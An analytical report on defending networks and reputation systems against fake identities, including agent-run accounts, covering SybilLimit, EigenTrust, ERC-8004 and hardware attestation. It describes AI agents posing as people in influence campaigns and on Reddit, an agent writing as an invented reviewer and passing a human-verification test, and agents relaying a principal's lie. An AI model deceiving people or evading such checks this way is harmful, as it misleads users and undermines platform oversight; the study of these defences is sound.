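The bound on accepted fake accounts grows in proportion to the number of attack edges, regardless of how many accounts the attacker creates. A network of a million honest participants loses its Byzantine guarantee once it accepts 500,000 fake accounts. At the simulated rates, an attacker needs 250 attack edges to reach that number under SybilGuard and 50,000 under SybilLimit.

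Further refinements can't help much, because Yu and colleagues proved that any method based only on how fast a network mixes must accept at least a constant number of fake accounts per attack edge. An attacker can attach a small group of fake accounts to each edge, and the group will look like an ordinary circle of friends.

### What researchers found in real networks

The guarantee depends on honest networks mixing fast and attack edges being rare. Between 2010 and 2012, several studies tested these assumptions on the social networks of the time.

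Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), found that real networks mix much more slowly than SybilLimit assumes. SybilLimit's designers had used routes of 10 steps on the blogging site LiveJournal and 15 on DBLP, a network of researchers linked by coauthored papers. A walk needed at least 1,500 to 2,500 steps on LiveJournal, and 100 to 400 on DBLP, YouTube and Facebook, for its end point to be reasonably close to random from every starting point. Walks from most starting points mixed faster than the worst ones, but still too slowly for SybilLimit. Mohaisen and colleagues also criticized the SybilLimit experiments for removing users with few links, which speeds up mixing, and for not measuring how many honest users the test rejected.

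Longer routes would let in more honest users but also more fabricated peers, because in SybilLimit's proof the number of fabricated peers per attack edge grows in proportion to route length. With 300 steps instead of 10, each edge would let in roughly 300 fabricated peers, and about 1,700 edges would be enough to break the Byzantine guarantee.

The slowest-mixing networks tended to be those where people had to know each other, such as networks of physics co-authors. Networks with looser ties often mixed faster, but loose ties are easier for an attacker to obtain. *SybilFrame* (2015) gives the example of Twitter, where many users follow back anyone who follows them, some to gain influence and others to be polite. It is therefore hard to find a network that satisfies both assumptions.

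The second assumption failed on Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied more than 660,000 fake accounts that the company had banned. More than 70% had no links to other fakes. The largest connected group had 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9.8 million attack edges, or about 155 per account. Most of the links within the group were accidental, because the attackers' software kept sending requests to the same kinds of popular users. At log n fakes per edge, 9.8 million attack edges would allow about 183 million fakes, which is more than Renren's total number of users.

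Users accepted only 26% of these accounts' friend requests, compared with 79% of those from ordinary users, but sending requests took almost no effort. In *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues (2012) ran a group of automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks and reported acceptance rates of up to 80%. The slides *Accelerating Graph Processing on Hybrid Systems* give an overall rate of 35.7% for 100 such accounts. Boshmaf and colleagues also found that Facebook's defences were not effective enough at stopping the accounts.

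Neither result refutes the mathematics, because SybilGuard required strong trust between people and warned that online friendships were quite different. But platforms usually have lists of online friends instead, which the studies showed to be a poor substitute.

Social links were more useful for deciding which accounts to investigate first. *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) describes SybilRank, a method that starts short random walks from accounts known to be honest. Short walks rarely cross the few attack edges, so they are less likely to end at a fake, after adjusting for how many links each account has. The platform ranks its accounts by this adjusted probability, and staff examine the lowest-ranked. SybilRank's developers reported in 2012 that about 90% of the 200,000 most suspicious accounts on Tuenti, a Spanish social network, deserved suspension,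 compared with about 5% of the accounts staff investigated after user complaints. These figures don't measure how many well-connected fakes the ranking missed.

### Can accounts run by language models win trust?

The bots of 2011 relied on attractive photos and large numbers of requests. Language models can also hold a conversation. In an experiment published in 2025 by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, participants chatted with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes, then judged which was the person. They chose GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character.

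For several months up to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum's users didn't know about the experiment. The accounts wrote more than 1,700 comments, some under invented identities such as a trauma counsellor. According to a draft paper, the accounts changed people's minds at three to six times the rate of human commenters.

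The forum's moderators objected that its members had not consented and that the accounts had manipulated them with false personal histories. Reddit also condemned the experiment, and the researchers decided not to publish the results. The draft is also limited as evidence about trust, because someone who concedes a point to a stranger has judged an argument and might still refuse to vouch for whoever made it.

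Influence campaigns provide some real-world evidence. In *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*, an investigation for The New York Times, Frenkel, Tan and Volz (2026) reported that hundreds of agents had opened networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with political posts. Their sources, US officials and security researchers, called the campaigns crude. The officials traced some to the Chinese and Iranian states and two to private Israeli companies.

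One of these companies, IntelEye, says it was doing defensive research. According to the Jerusalem Post's summary of the *NYT* investigation, IntelEye bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them. Only about 1,000 of the accounts worked, and the company's co-founder said their comments did not attract much engagement.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans and drew almost 80,000 followers. They are probably the 35 accounts described in Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), which had about 79,400 followers on Instagram. Meta mentions AI-generated content but not agents, so the claim that agents ran the accounts rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026) adds that the operators asked well-known politicians and news outlets to collaborate, which would have been closer to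 an endorsement than a follow, but none of these attempts succeeded.

Fake accounts can have convincing profiles and still attract little attention from real users. A Russian network in Meta's report invented analysts and journalists, made AI-generated videos of them talking to the camera, and created a fictitious think tank that supposedly employed them. It spent about $6,400 on advertising, but only about 200 accounts followed its Facebook pages and about 200 followed its Instagram accounts. The Record describes an earlier Iranian network whose accounts tried to build relationships before introducing political messages. They had about 41,000 followers but got minimal engagement from real users.

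It is also unclear how common agent-run accounts are. Two Six Technologies' *More sophistication, less slop* found 5,000 to 11,000 active fake accounts on X for each of Russia and China, with no major increase from 2024 to 2026. It concludes that these countries are not widely using agents to create accounts and are probably using AI to improve their posts.

### The guarantee when persuasion is cheap

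SybilLimit doesn't require the attacker to run the agreed software or tell the truth, so in this respect it holds against a capable agent. Its weak point is the judgement of honest people. If each attack edge costs t to obtain and admits a fabricated peers, the cost of breaking the Byzantine guarantee against h honest participants is

t × h / (2a).

With a million honest participants and ten fakes per edge, an attacker needs 50,000 edges to add 500,000 fakes. If winning each person's trust takes ten hours of work at $10 an hour, that costs $5 million. If an agent can do it for a dollar's worth of computation, the total falls to $50,000, or ten cents per fake. The theorem still holds, but the network is much less protected.

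Online friendships were easy for fake accounts to get even before language models. At Renren's acceptance rate, 50,000 links would take about 192,000 requests. A thousand accounts sending 20 requests a day could make that many in ten days. Links based on following would be even easier to get. If a network of a million users counted each of the Iranian accounts' 79,400 followers as a trust link, SybilLimit could admit almost 800,000 fakes.

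The guarantee is more likely to hold if a link requires more than good writing, such as having met in person or worked together for years. An agent can't meet that requirement by itself, although its principal could pay people to vouch for it. But networks built on such ties seem to mix slowly, and they would exclude honest newcomers who don't know anyone. An agent also has no relatives or childhood friends, so its place in the network would have to come from its principal. SybilLimit would then be limiting fabricated principals.

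An attacker can also steal or buy accounts that already have real friends. SybilLimit treats a compromised honest account as a fake, so all its links to honest people become attack edges. A thousand such accounts with 50 real friends each would provide the 50,000 edges at once. An attacker could get the edges without taking over any accounts if people let their own agents accept friend requests and those agents were easy to persuade. The invented reviewers in the UK test didn't need any links, because GitHub let strangers comment.

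### Detecting fakes by their behaviour

On Renren, Yang and colleagues detected fake accounts more successfully from their behavior than from their social ties. Their detector looked at how many friend requests an account sent, how many were accepted, and how often the account's friends knew each other. The last measure averaged 0.0386 for ordinary users and 0.0006 for fakes, whose friends were mostly strangers to one another. In a test on 1,000 accounts of each kind, simple thresholds caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the ordinary users. Renren used the detector to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

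A small error rate can still affect many people. If 1% of Renren's 120 million accounts had been fake, a detector with those rates would have flagged about 1.18 million fakes and 594,000 honest users, so a third of the flagged accounts would have belonged to honest users. A platform would need a second check before banning anyone.

A capable agent could avoid each of Renren's signals by sending fewer requests, writing better ones and choosing people who already know each other. But sending fewer requests also gives each account fewer attack edges, so a detector can slow the agent down without catching it. The attacker would then need more accounts and would have to keep them from looking coordinated.

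Meta relies heavily on such signs of coordination. Every influence network described in its 2026 report used some form of generative AI. Meta says it identified them through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, which are hard to hide completely even with AI. One network renamed several dormant pages at the same time, and another posted identical stories from different accounts within a short time. Meta concludes that detecting networks by their behaviour still works, but its evidence is one-sided because the report can include only networks that Meta caught. Meta also warns that the speed and scale of automated campaigns may become a bigger problem than the quality of their content.

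The company that provides a model can watch for misuse as well. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that produced posts in the voices of Americans from various backgrounds. OpenAI could ban them because they used its service. But the agents in the Times investigation ran on Chinese models that anyone can download. As ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026) explains, no company can shut down a model that runs on private hardware, so only the platforms could stop these agents.

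Yu and colleagues designed SybilLimit for networks without a central operator, where nobody sees enough of everyone's behaviour to notice that a thousand well-behaved accounts are working together. Participants could share their observations, but fake participants could submit false ones.

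## From EigenTrust to ERC-8004: trusting agents by their record

A reputation system turns past ratings or dealings into a trust score, so anyone who invents many peers can attack it with false ratings. In the early 2000s, eBay added up each trader's ratings from the last six months, counting a stranger's rating as much as a trusted trader's. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) proposed weighting each rating by the reputation of whoever gave it. The method was meant for file-sharing networks, where malicious participants answered almost any search with fake files.

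### How EigenTrust weighs ratings

The calculation has three steps:

1. Participant i subtracts its bad downloads from j from its good ones. The result is s_ij.
2. It sets negative results to zero and divides by the total, c_ij = max(s_ij, 0) / Σ_k max(s_ik, 0). Each participant therefore has one unit of trust to share out, however many ratings it gives. These shares form a table C.
3. Starting from an initial list of scores t, the network repeats the update t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap until the scores stop changing.

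In the term Cᵀt, each participant passes its current score to others in the proportions it chose in step 2. The list p assigns a fixed amount of trust to a few pre-trusted peers, such as the network's designers, and a, a number between 0 and 1, sets their weight. A participant who trusts nobody is treated as trusting the pre-trusted peers.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara are honest, while X and Y are fake peers controlled by the same party. Ann splits her trust equally between Ben and Cara, and Ben gives all of his to Ann. Cara gives Ann 80% and X 20%, because X once sent her a good file. X and Y give all their trust to each other. Ann is the only pre-trusted peer, and a = 0.2.

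If Ann starts with all the trust, the first update leaves her with the fixed 0.2 and gives Ben and Cara 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 each. In the second update, Cara passes 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.064 to X, and Ann's score rises to 0.776. The table shows where the scores settle, along with two versions of the network without pre-trusted peers.

| Version | Ann | Ben | Cara | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
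| No fixed trust (a = 0) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fixed trust shared equally among all five | 23.0% | 13.2% | 13.2% | 50.6% |
| Fixed trust for Ann only | 47.2% | 18.9% | 18.9% | 15.1% |

With a = 0, trust leaks from Cara to X in every round and never comes back, so the fabricated peers end up with all of it. With Ann as the pre-trusted peer, a fifth of all trust returns to her in every round. If L is the amount of trust that honest participants place in the fabricated peers, the group's total score S settles where S = (1 − a)(S + L), or

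S = L × (1 − a) / a.

Here L is 20% of Cara's score, or 3.8%, and S is four times that. The number of fabricated peers doesn't appear in the formula, so a thousand of them would still share 15.1%. As with SybilLimit's attack edges, their share depends on how much trust the attacker wins from honest people. But if everyone gets an equal part of the fixed trust, a thousand fabricated peers among three honest participants would hold more than 99% of the total.

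Inventing Y still raises X's score from 3.4% to 8.4%, because without Y, X would have nobody to recommend and its trust would flow back to Ann. The choice of pre-trusted peers matters even more. If the designers had mistakenly picked X as a second pre-trusted peer, with half the fixed trust, X and Y's combined share would be 58%.

### How attackers did in the simulations

Kamvar and colleagues simulated a network in which 40% of participants were malicious and rated one another highly. When participants chose download sources at random, about 87% of downloads were fake. EigenTrust reduced this to about 10%. Even without attackers, about 5% would have been fake because of honest participants' mistakes.

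Attackers spread more fake files when they sometimes sent genuine ones. In a network where 20 of 73 participants were malicious, fake downloads reached 28% when the attackers sent genuine files half the time. Attackers could also divide the work, with some sending only genuine files and using the reputation they earned to recommend partners that sent only fakes. About 500 genuine uploads then led to 5,000 fake downloads, twice as many as when each attacker did both jobs.

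Kamvar and colleagues assumed that participants who provide honest files are also likely to give honest ratings. This assumption relies on a form of honest computation, which the attackers with clean records deliberately violate by giving dishonest ratings. They never send a fake file, so nobody has a reason to rate them badly. A capable agent could do this for months, since good work takes it little more than computation.

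The score calculation also depends on the number of names. Participants can't compute their own scores, so EigenTrust assigns several others to compute each score and takes a majority vote. A group with more than 40% of the network could influence the results. Kamvar and colleagues thought this unlikely without a Sybil attack and suggested a sign-up test meant to be one that computers can't pass, but the agent in the UK test passed a test of this kind.

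Attackers can also exploit how EigenTrust treats newcomers. Newcomers start with a score of zero, so EigenTrust sends them 10% of downloads to let them build a reputation. An attacker can send one fake file, discard the name and return with a new one. If 990 fake newcomers compete with ten honest ones, the honest ones together get about 0.1% of all downloads and can hardly build a reputation.

### Why cheap names make newcomers pay

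The trouble with newcomers goes beyond EigenTrust. Friedman and Resnick (2001) proved in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that any community where people can freely take new names has to treat newcomers badly if it wants its members to cooperate.

In the model, members meet in random pairs and each chooses whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, they get 1 each, and if both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before, but not who is behind it.

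When members can't change their names, they can deter cheating by cheating anyone who cheated in the previous round and cooperating with everyone else, including newcomers. A cheater then gains an extra payoff of 1 in one round but loses more in the next. When members can change names freely, a cheater can take the extra 1 and return as a newcomer. This works every time if the community welcomes newcomers, so a new name must be worth less than an old one with a good record.

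A community could instead threaten to stop all cooperation after a single offence. Nobody would then have a reason to cheat, and the community could welcome newcomers. But one malicious member or one mistake would end cooperation for everybody.

In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers cooperate while established members are allowed to cheat them some of the time, as a form of dues. This makes a new name less valuable with the smallest total loss. When an established member cheats a newcomer, the newcomer loses 2 compared with cooperation and the member gains 1, so the pair loses 1 in total. If both refused to cooperate, the pair would lose 2, and the established member would also be worse off.

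If a share α of members leaves in each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff in a large community with rare mistakes is at most

1 − α / (2 − α),

where 1 would be full cooperation. With a tenth of the members leaving each round, the community loses about 5%. With a fifth, it loses 11%. Friedman and Resnick proved that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better.

Real communities also make newcomers accept worse terms. When people traded cards online for the game Magic, a newcomer had to send their card first and hope that the established trader would send one back. New sellers on eBay might have to accept lower prices.

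The argument does not require anyone to be honest, so it applies to capable agents too. But dues deter cheating only if they exceed what a fraud brings in. In the model a cheat never gains more than 1 per round, whereas an agent that handles payments may get the chance to steal thousands of dollars. An agent can also pay dues under hundreds of names at once, while a person would struggle to keep up that many relationships.

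Entry fees would let a community trust newcomers immediately, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats can exclude poor members. Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent pseudonym per community, which requires somebody to check that nobody gets two.

### Why a formula that ignores names cannot resist copies

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved a second limit in 2005, on symmetric reputation functions. These depend only on the pattern of ratings, so the results would be the same if the participants swapped names. Counting positive ratings is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust if everyone gets an equal share of the fixed trust.

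Suppose Dora ranks below Eve. Dora invents a copy of every participant and has the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The network now consists of two identical halves. A symmetric function depends only on the pattern of ratings, so it has to give Eve's copy the same score as Eve. Dora controls that copy, so she now has an identity that scores as high as Eve without having done any good work.

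In a network of a thousand members, this attack takes a thousand invented names. Limiting the number of invented names wouldn't solve the problem, because no symmetric function can protect its ranking even from attackers who add just one, according to Loiseau's lecture slides in *Network Economics* (2016).

Trusting particular participants in advance breaks the symmetry, because a copy of Ann would not be pre-trusted even if it imitated her ratings perfectly. That is not enough by itself, since X more than doubled its score by inventing Y even when Ann was the pre-trusted peer. But Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) point out in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* that Cheng and Friedman also showed that certain asymmetric functions do resist Sybil attacks. These functions compute scores from one participant's point of view.

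One of them treats each trust rating as a pipe with a limited capacity. Ann's score for Dora is the largest flow that can get from Ann to Dora. Any peers Dora invents can receive flow only through the pipes that already led to her, so none of them can score higher than she did. Dora can still improve her rank by lowering others' scores. If much of the flow from Ann to Eve passes through Dora, Dora may overtake Eve by withdrawing her rating of Eve.

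A method called PathRank closes this gap by ranking each participant by the shortest path from Ann, where higher trust makes a link shorter. Everyone who ranks above Dora has a shorter path than she does, so that path can't go through her, and nothing she or her fabricated peers report can lower their rank. No path to a fabricated peer is shorter than the path to Dora.

These methods protect the scores of individual names but don't limit the number of names. If Dora has earned a high score with Ann, she can give almost the same score to each of a hundred fabricated agents. That makes little difference when Ann wants to choose one reliable partner, because any of the hundred is as trustworthy as Dora. But if Ann counts how many well-rated agents support a proposal, Dora gets a hundred votes.

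### Stars for sale on GitHub

GitHub users can star a project, and many programmers take the number of stars as a sign of quality. The count is symmetric, since every account's star counts equally. In a study from December 2024, Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's public activity records from July 2019 to October 2024 for stars that somebody had probably bought. Their software, StarScout, looked for accounts that did almost nothing on the site except give out a star, and for groups of accounts that starred the same projects at around the same time.

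The first search found about 4.5 million suspicious stars. The researchers then kept only projects with a conspicuous burst of these stars, which left 3.1 million from 278,000 accounts on 15,835 projects. Most of the projects were short-lived and spread malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency tools. Other projects seem to have bought stars to attract real users, but the effect lasted less than two months.

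The researchers couldn't see any payments, so some of these stars may not have been bought. The total could also be too low, because StarScout finds accounts that behave mechanically and could miss those that a capable agent ran more carefully. EigenTrust would give such an account little weight until honest developers came to trust it, but a developer who accepts a useful bug fix from the account may well start to trust it.

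Honest users can distort ratings too. On eBay, people hesitated to leave negative comments because they feared retaliation. Friedman and Resnick also mention a buyer who, after a mix-up, got back more than the purchase price, along with a request not to complain in public. Still, two early studies suggested that negative comments lowered sellers' prices for at least some types of goods, while positive comments had no clear effect.

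### What the ERC-8004 registry records

ERC-8004 is a standard for listing and rating agents on the Ethereum blockchain. Its developers proposed it in August 2025 and launched it on Ethereum's main network in January 2026. It has three registries, which any program can read without a platform's permission.

| Registry | What it stores | Who can write to it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | a unique token for each agent, with a link to a file that gives its name, description and contact addresses | anyone can register an agent; only its owner or someone the owner authorises can change the entry |
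| Reputation | a rating, with optional labels and a link to further details | any blockchain address except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators |
| Validation | a request to check an agent's work, and a result from 0 to 100 | the owner or an operator makes the request; only the validator named in it can answer |

An owner can easily evade the ban on rating their own agent, because creating another address is free. Suppose 20 real customers rate an agent 40 out of 100 on average. If the owner adds 180 ratings of 100 from invented customers, the average rises to 94. All 200 ratings carry valid signatures, and the blockchain preserves the false ones along with the real ones.

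The standard's developers acknowledge this risk. A program requesting an agent's average rating from the registry must specify which addresses' ratings to include. This makes the calculation asymmetric in Cheng and Friedman's sense, since each reader can start from customers they trust. It also leaves readers to decide which customers to trust, which is the hardest part. Someone new to the network doesn't know any customers and will probably rely on a ranking site's selection, which makes the site a kind of pre-trusted peer.

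A customer can attach proof of payment to a rating. That would make false ratings more expensive if the money went to a stranger, but an owner who pays their own agent gets the money back, as in the circular x402 payments.

Validation is more promising for work that somebody can check, such as a calculation or a piece of code. Its value depends on the validator, whom the owner chooses. If the owner also controls the validator, a score of 100 is no evidence that the work is correct. The standard leaves it to others to pay validators and to punish them for false results.

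A blockchain can't fill these gaps by itself. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* that a blockchain can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its use of a tool is safe.

### Agents' claims about themselves

An agent's owner supplies its description in a registry and has a reason to exaggerate. Choosing agents by their self-reported quality can give worse results than choosing at random, according to the summary in Xia and Wang's *When Should Agent Trust Be Conditional?* (2026) of Prakash's *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing* (2026).

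This happens when the worst agents exaggerate most. Suppose three agents succeed at 90%, 70% and 40% of their tasks. The first two report their rates truthfully and the third claims 99%. Choosing an agent at random succeeds about 67% of the time, while choosing the one with the highest claim succeeds only 40% of the time. If all three exaggerated by the same amount, ranking them by their claims would still give the right order.

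Prakash proposes having the protocol attest an agent's identity and attaching contracts to the tasks the agent takes on. This addresses false claims, but an agent can also mislead with a record that is entirely true.

### Borrowing a reputation from an easier task

A single score can hide large differences between skills. Xia and Wang analysed published results for 14 agents on AppWorld, a set of tasks using everyday apps. Each agent combined a language model with a scaffold, the software that organises the model's work. The agent with the best overall score completed 48.8% of the tasks. Choosing the best agent for each app would have raised this to 54.2%.

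Separate scores have less evidence behind them, because an agent may have tried a particular skill only a few times or not at all. One remedy is to borrow evidence from a related skill. If an agent has n_t results for the target skill with an average of o_t, and n_r results for the related skill with an average of o_r, its estimated score is

(n_t × o_t + β × n_r × o_r) / (n_t + β × n_r).

The number β determines how much a related result counts. Xia and Wang used 0.1, so ten related results weigh as much as one direct result.

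An attacker can exploit how the method scores an agent that has never tried the target skill. In that case n_t is zero, β × n_r cancels out, and the estimate is o_r, so a single perfect result in an easy skill gives the agent a perfect estimate in a harder one.

Xia and Wang tested this by adding a simulated attacker to the AppWorld data. The attacker had perfect results with a note-taking app and no ability with the phone app. Honest agents that were good with one app tended to be good with the other, so borrowing seemed justified. The system therefore sent the phone tasks to the attacker, and the system's shortfall compared with the best available agent rose from 0 to 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1.

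Several plausible defences failed. Limiting how many note-taking results an agent can collect doesn't help, since the attack needs only one. Reducing β doesn't help unless it reaches zero, because any other value cancels out. Borrowing only between correlated skills made no difference, because these two were correlated. A detector flagged every attacker but had no effect until the system acted on its warnings.

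The attack stopped when the system refused to borrow evidence for agents with no direct results in the target skill. An attacker could get around this rule by attempting one phone task and failing, but it then needed 64 perfect note-taking results to win the phone tasks again. After two or more failures, 64 were not enough, and Xia and Wang didn't test higher numbers.

The rule is a form of dues, since a newcomer has to complete at least one real task before its other experience counts. A platform could make this easy by giving each newcomer a test task. But the rule works only where results are easy to verify. Xia and Wang studied tasks that a program can check. They exclude work such as translation or writing, where the only evidence may be customers' opinions and an attacker can again invent customers.

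### When betrayal pays

An agent may earn every one of its ratings and then cheat when enough money is at stake. Suppose it makes a profit of m on each deal, and after each one there is a probability δ that another will follow. The future value of its good name is then

m × δ / (1 − δ).

With a profit of $2 per deal and a 99% chance of another, the agent's name is worth $198. A fraud that brings in $500 is therefore profitable even if everyone finds out immediately and nobody deals with the agent again. If the owner plans to close the business, the chance of another deal, δ, drops to zero and any fraud is profitable.

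Ratings give little warning in this case because the record is spotless until the last deal. They can also fail if an agent cheats rarely and keeps trading. Kamvar and colleagues describe a participant that sends a virus in one of every hundred downloads, and admit that EigenTrust does not deal with it. The participant gets 98 points for 99 good files and one bad one, compared with 100 for a participant that never cheats.

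**Deposits.** A forfeitable deposit adds to what the agent has to lose, but only if someone can prove the fraud.

Many systems also give recent ratings more weight. After 200 good deals followed by ten bad ones, an agent still has an unweighted average of 95%. If each rating loses a tenth of its weight with every later deal, the score drops to about 35%. But the bad ratings fade just as quickly, and after 20 more good deals the score is back at 92%. This weighting therefore helps against an agent whose work is getting worse, but much less against one that cheats occasionally or disappears with the money. Weighting each rating by the value of the deal would make it harder to build a reputation on small sales and use it to commit a large fraud.

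**Limits on exposure.** Customers can also keep each deal small enough that cheating isn't worthwhile. In the example, an agent that can steal at most $100 at a time would lose more by cheating than it gained. The limit has to cover all the agent's open deals combined, because an agent with ten customers could cheat them all on the same day and take $1,000. Each customer sees only their own deal, so a platform or registry would have to track the total.

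*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* develops this idea into a protocol that limits the damage from each malicious user. In the worst case, the loss per user grows more slowly than the average number of dealings and doesn't depend on how many users there are. Nobody has to recognise a cheat in advance, so the limit holds however convincing the agent is. But like a per-account limit on posting speed, it works only if new names are hard to get.

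### A different model under the same name

An agent's good record may also come from a model it no longer uses. The agent keeps its old ratings even if its owner switches to a cheaper model, changes its instructions or connects it to different tools. In the AppWorld results, the best agents for the payment app and the music app used the same model with different scaffolds, so even a change of scaffold can make old results misleading.

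Suppose an agent has 1,000 ratings, 98% of them good, then switches to a model that succeeds only 60% of the time. Its overall average would fall to 90% only after about 267 more deals, 107 of them failures. If the score covered only the last 50 deals, it would fall to 90% after about 11.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, criticise EigenTrust and similar methods for assuming that identities are relatively stable. They propose linking each identity to both a responsible user and the agent's code, and keeping separate reputations for different topics. A customer could then see when the code had changed and give less weight to older ratings. But many agents call a model on another company's servers, and that company can replace the model without changing the agent's code.

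Owners could report such changes themselves, but those who made their agents worse would have little reason to. Even an honest owner might not report an improvement if it meant starting again with no ratings. Software attestation could reveal some changes without the owner's cooperation, as long as it covered the model as well as the program that calls it.

An owner can also sell a name along with its reputation. Friedman and Resnick cite work by the economist Steven Tadelis, who found that the chance to sell a good name can give its owner a reason to protect its reputation for as long as they hold it. But the sale also lets a less able buyer benefit from the seller's record. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and the blockchain records the transfer, so readers could discount any ratings from before the sale. An owner who wants to avoid this can privately give the buyer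 the key that controls the token, and the registry would show no change of owner.

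## Hardware attestation: proving which program is running

In remote attestation, a machine's hardware signs a statement about the program it is running. A customer can use this statement to check whether an agent still uses the model on which its reputation is based. This requires a trusted execution environment, a part of the computer that the processor protects even from the software controlling the rest of the machine.

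### From a protected region to a signed report

Suppose a shop runs a sales agent on a rented server, using a language model whose weights anyone can download. A customer's software wants to check the agent before negotiating with it. The server has an Intel processor with Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), a feature that protects whole virtual machines, and an Nvidia GPU, which does most of the model's arithmetic. AMD's equivalent of TDX is SEV-SNP. The check has seven steps:

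1. The processor sets up a protected virtual machine. It encrypts the machine's memory and keeps out the hypervisor, the software that manages all virtual machines on the server. The GPU runs in a matching protected mode.
2. Trusted firmware hashes the program as it loads. The result is the launch measurement, m. Changing a single character of the program would change m.
3. The customer's software sends a random number r as a fresh challenge.
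4. The virtual machine generates a key pair for communication and computes d = hash(r | k), where k is the new public key. The hardware then signs a report that contains m, d, the firmware version and whether debug mode is on. The GPU signs a separate report about its own firmware and settings.
5. The customer's software checks both signatures against certificate chains that lead back to Intel and Nvidia.
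6. It compares m with the value it expects. It rejects the agent if the two differ, if the firmware has known flaws, or if debug mode is on, since that would let the hypervisor read the memory.
7. It recomputes d from its own challenge and the public key it has received, and opens an encrypted connection with that key. Only the protected virtual machine should have the private key, so only the measured program should be able to answer.

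Sakurai (2026) explains in *TEE Anchor* that a processor's maker can vouch for its signing key because the maker knows either the key or the secret from which the processor derives it. The customer therefore has to trust the maker, which could in principle sign reports for machines that don't exist.

A model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes and usually load after the program has started, so the launch measurement doesn't include them directly. Developers usually solve this by writing the expected hash of the weights into the program, which then loads only weights that match.

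### What a valid report proves about an agent

With this arrangement, a valid report proves that a genuine processor started this exact code and that the code accepts only these exact weights. The report also ties the connection to that program, so the shop can't pass the check with one model and then answer with a cheaper one.

Attestation could make safety training useful to people outside the company that did it. The maintainer of myNetwork couldn't see which model was behind an account, so it wouldn't have helped him to know that Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code in AISI's simulated scenarios. If Anthropic ran its models on attested hardware and published their measurements, a maintainer could accept contributions only from agents that prove they run Opus 5.5.

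But to know which program m identifies, the customer needs the code and the weights, or has to trust someone who has examined them. Developers keep the weights of their strongest models secret, so customers would have to trust the developer about which model m belongs to. Without that trust, a matching m shows only that the program is the same as last time.

The measurement m describes the program only at launch. If an agent reads a web page an hour later and follows malicious instructions in it, m stays the same.

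### What the measurement leaves out

Attestation shows which model a customer is dealing with, but an unaltered model can still lie. In the UK test, the agent that wrote as Lena Brandt was the real Mythos 5, and an attestation report would have confirmed this. Customers need other evidence about how the model behaves.

The measurement m also doesn't cover an agent's tools or inputs. It covers fixed instructions if they are part of the program, but not the emails, web pages and messages that arrive while the program runs. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent's principal gives it false information. Two agents had to arrange a meeting between a professor and a student, and one of them told the other that its existing appointment had been cancelled. The models refused direct requests to lie, but they passed on the false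 claim when their principal presented it as a fact.

The deception succeeded in every run when both agents used GPT-5.4, and in 20% to 30% of runs when one of them used Claude Opus 4.8. The gap between the models may be smaller than it looks, because the researchers had refined their prompts on GPT-5.4. Every agent in this experiment, including the one that spread the lie, could have passed attestation.

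Finally, one owner can run a thousand genuine copies, each producing a valid report with the same m and its own communication key. A platform could count processors instead, since Sakurai notes that all the major systems give each processor a unique identifier. If the owner ran 50 agents on each server, the thousand copies would count as 20 processors. But 50 unrelated shops renting space on one server would count as one, and the owner could spread the copies over more machines. Owners would need more hardware to gain more influence, much as in Bitcoin, but the platform still wouldn't know how many parties there are.

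### Attacks published in 2025 and 2026

A valid report is weak evidence of which program is running if an attacker can extract the signing key or change the measurement before the hardware signs it. Researchers did both repeatedly in these two years.

| Attack | What it broke | Access needed | Equipment | Makers' response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | secrecy of protected memory on Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory | physical | about $50 | Intel and AMD: out of scope |
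| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Intel attestation keys, and with them Nvidia's attestation; signing keys inside AMD virtual machines | physical, plus control of the server's software | under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: out of scope; Nvidia acknowledged the issue |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | AMD memory protection and attestation | control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the start-up firmware | none | AMD issued patches |
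| DDRop (September 2026) | Intel memory protection and attestation; AMD memory protection | one brief visit, plus control of the server's software | $159 | researchers informed Intel and AMD in advance |
| Mior (November 2026) | AMD memory protection and attestation | control of the hypervisor and BIOS | a device such as a graphics card | AMD issued firmware and planned a further update for December |
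| Skyfall (November 2026) | secrecy of AMD virtual machines, including a disk-encryption key | control of the hypervisor | none | AMD issued microcode and planned a further update for November |

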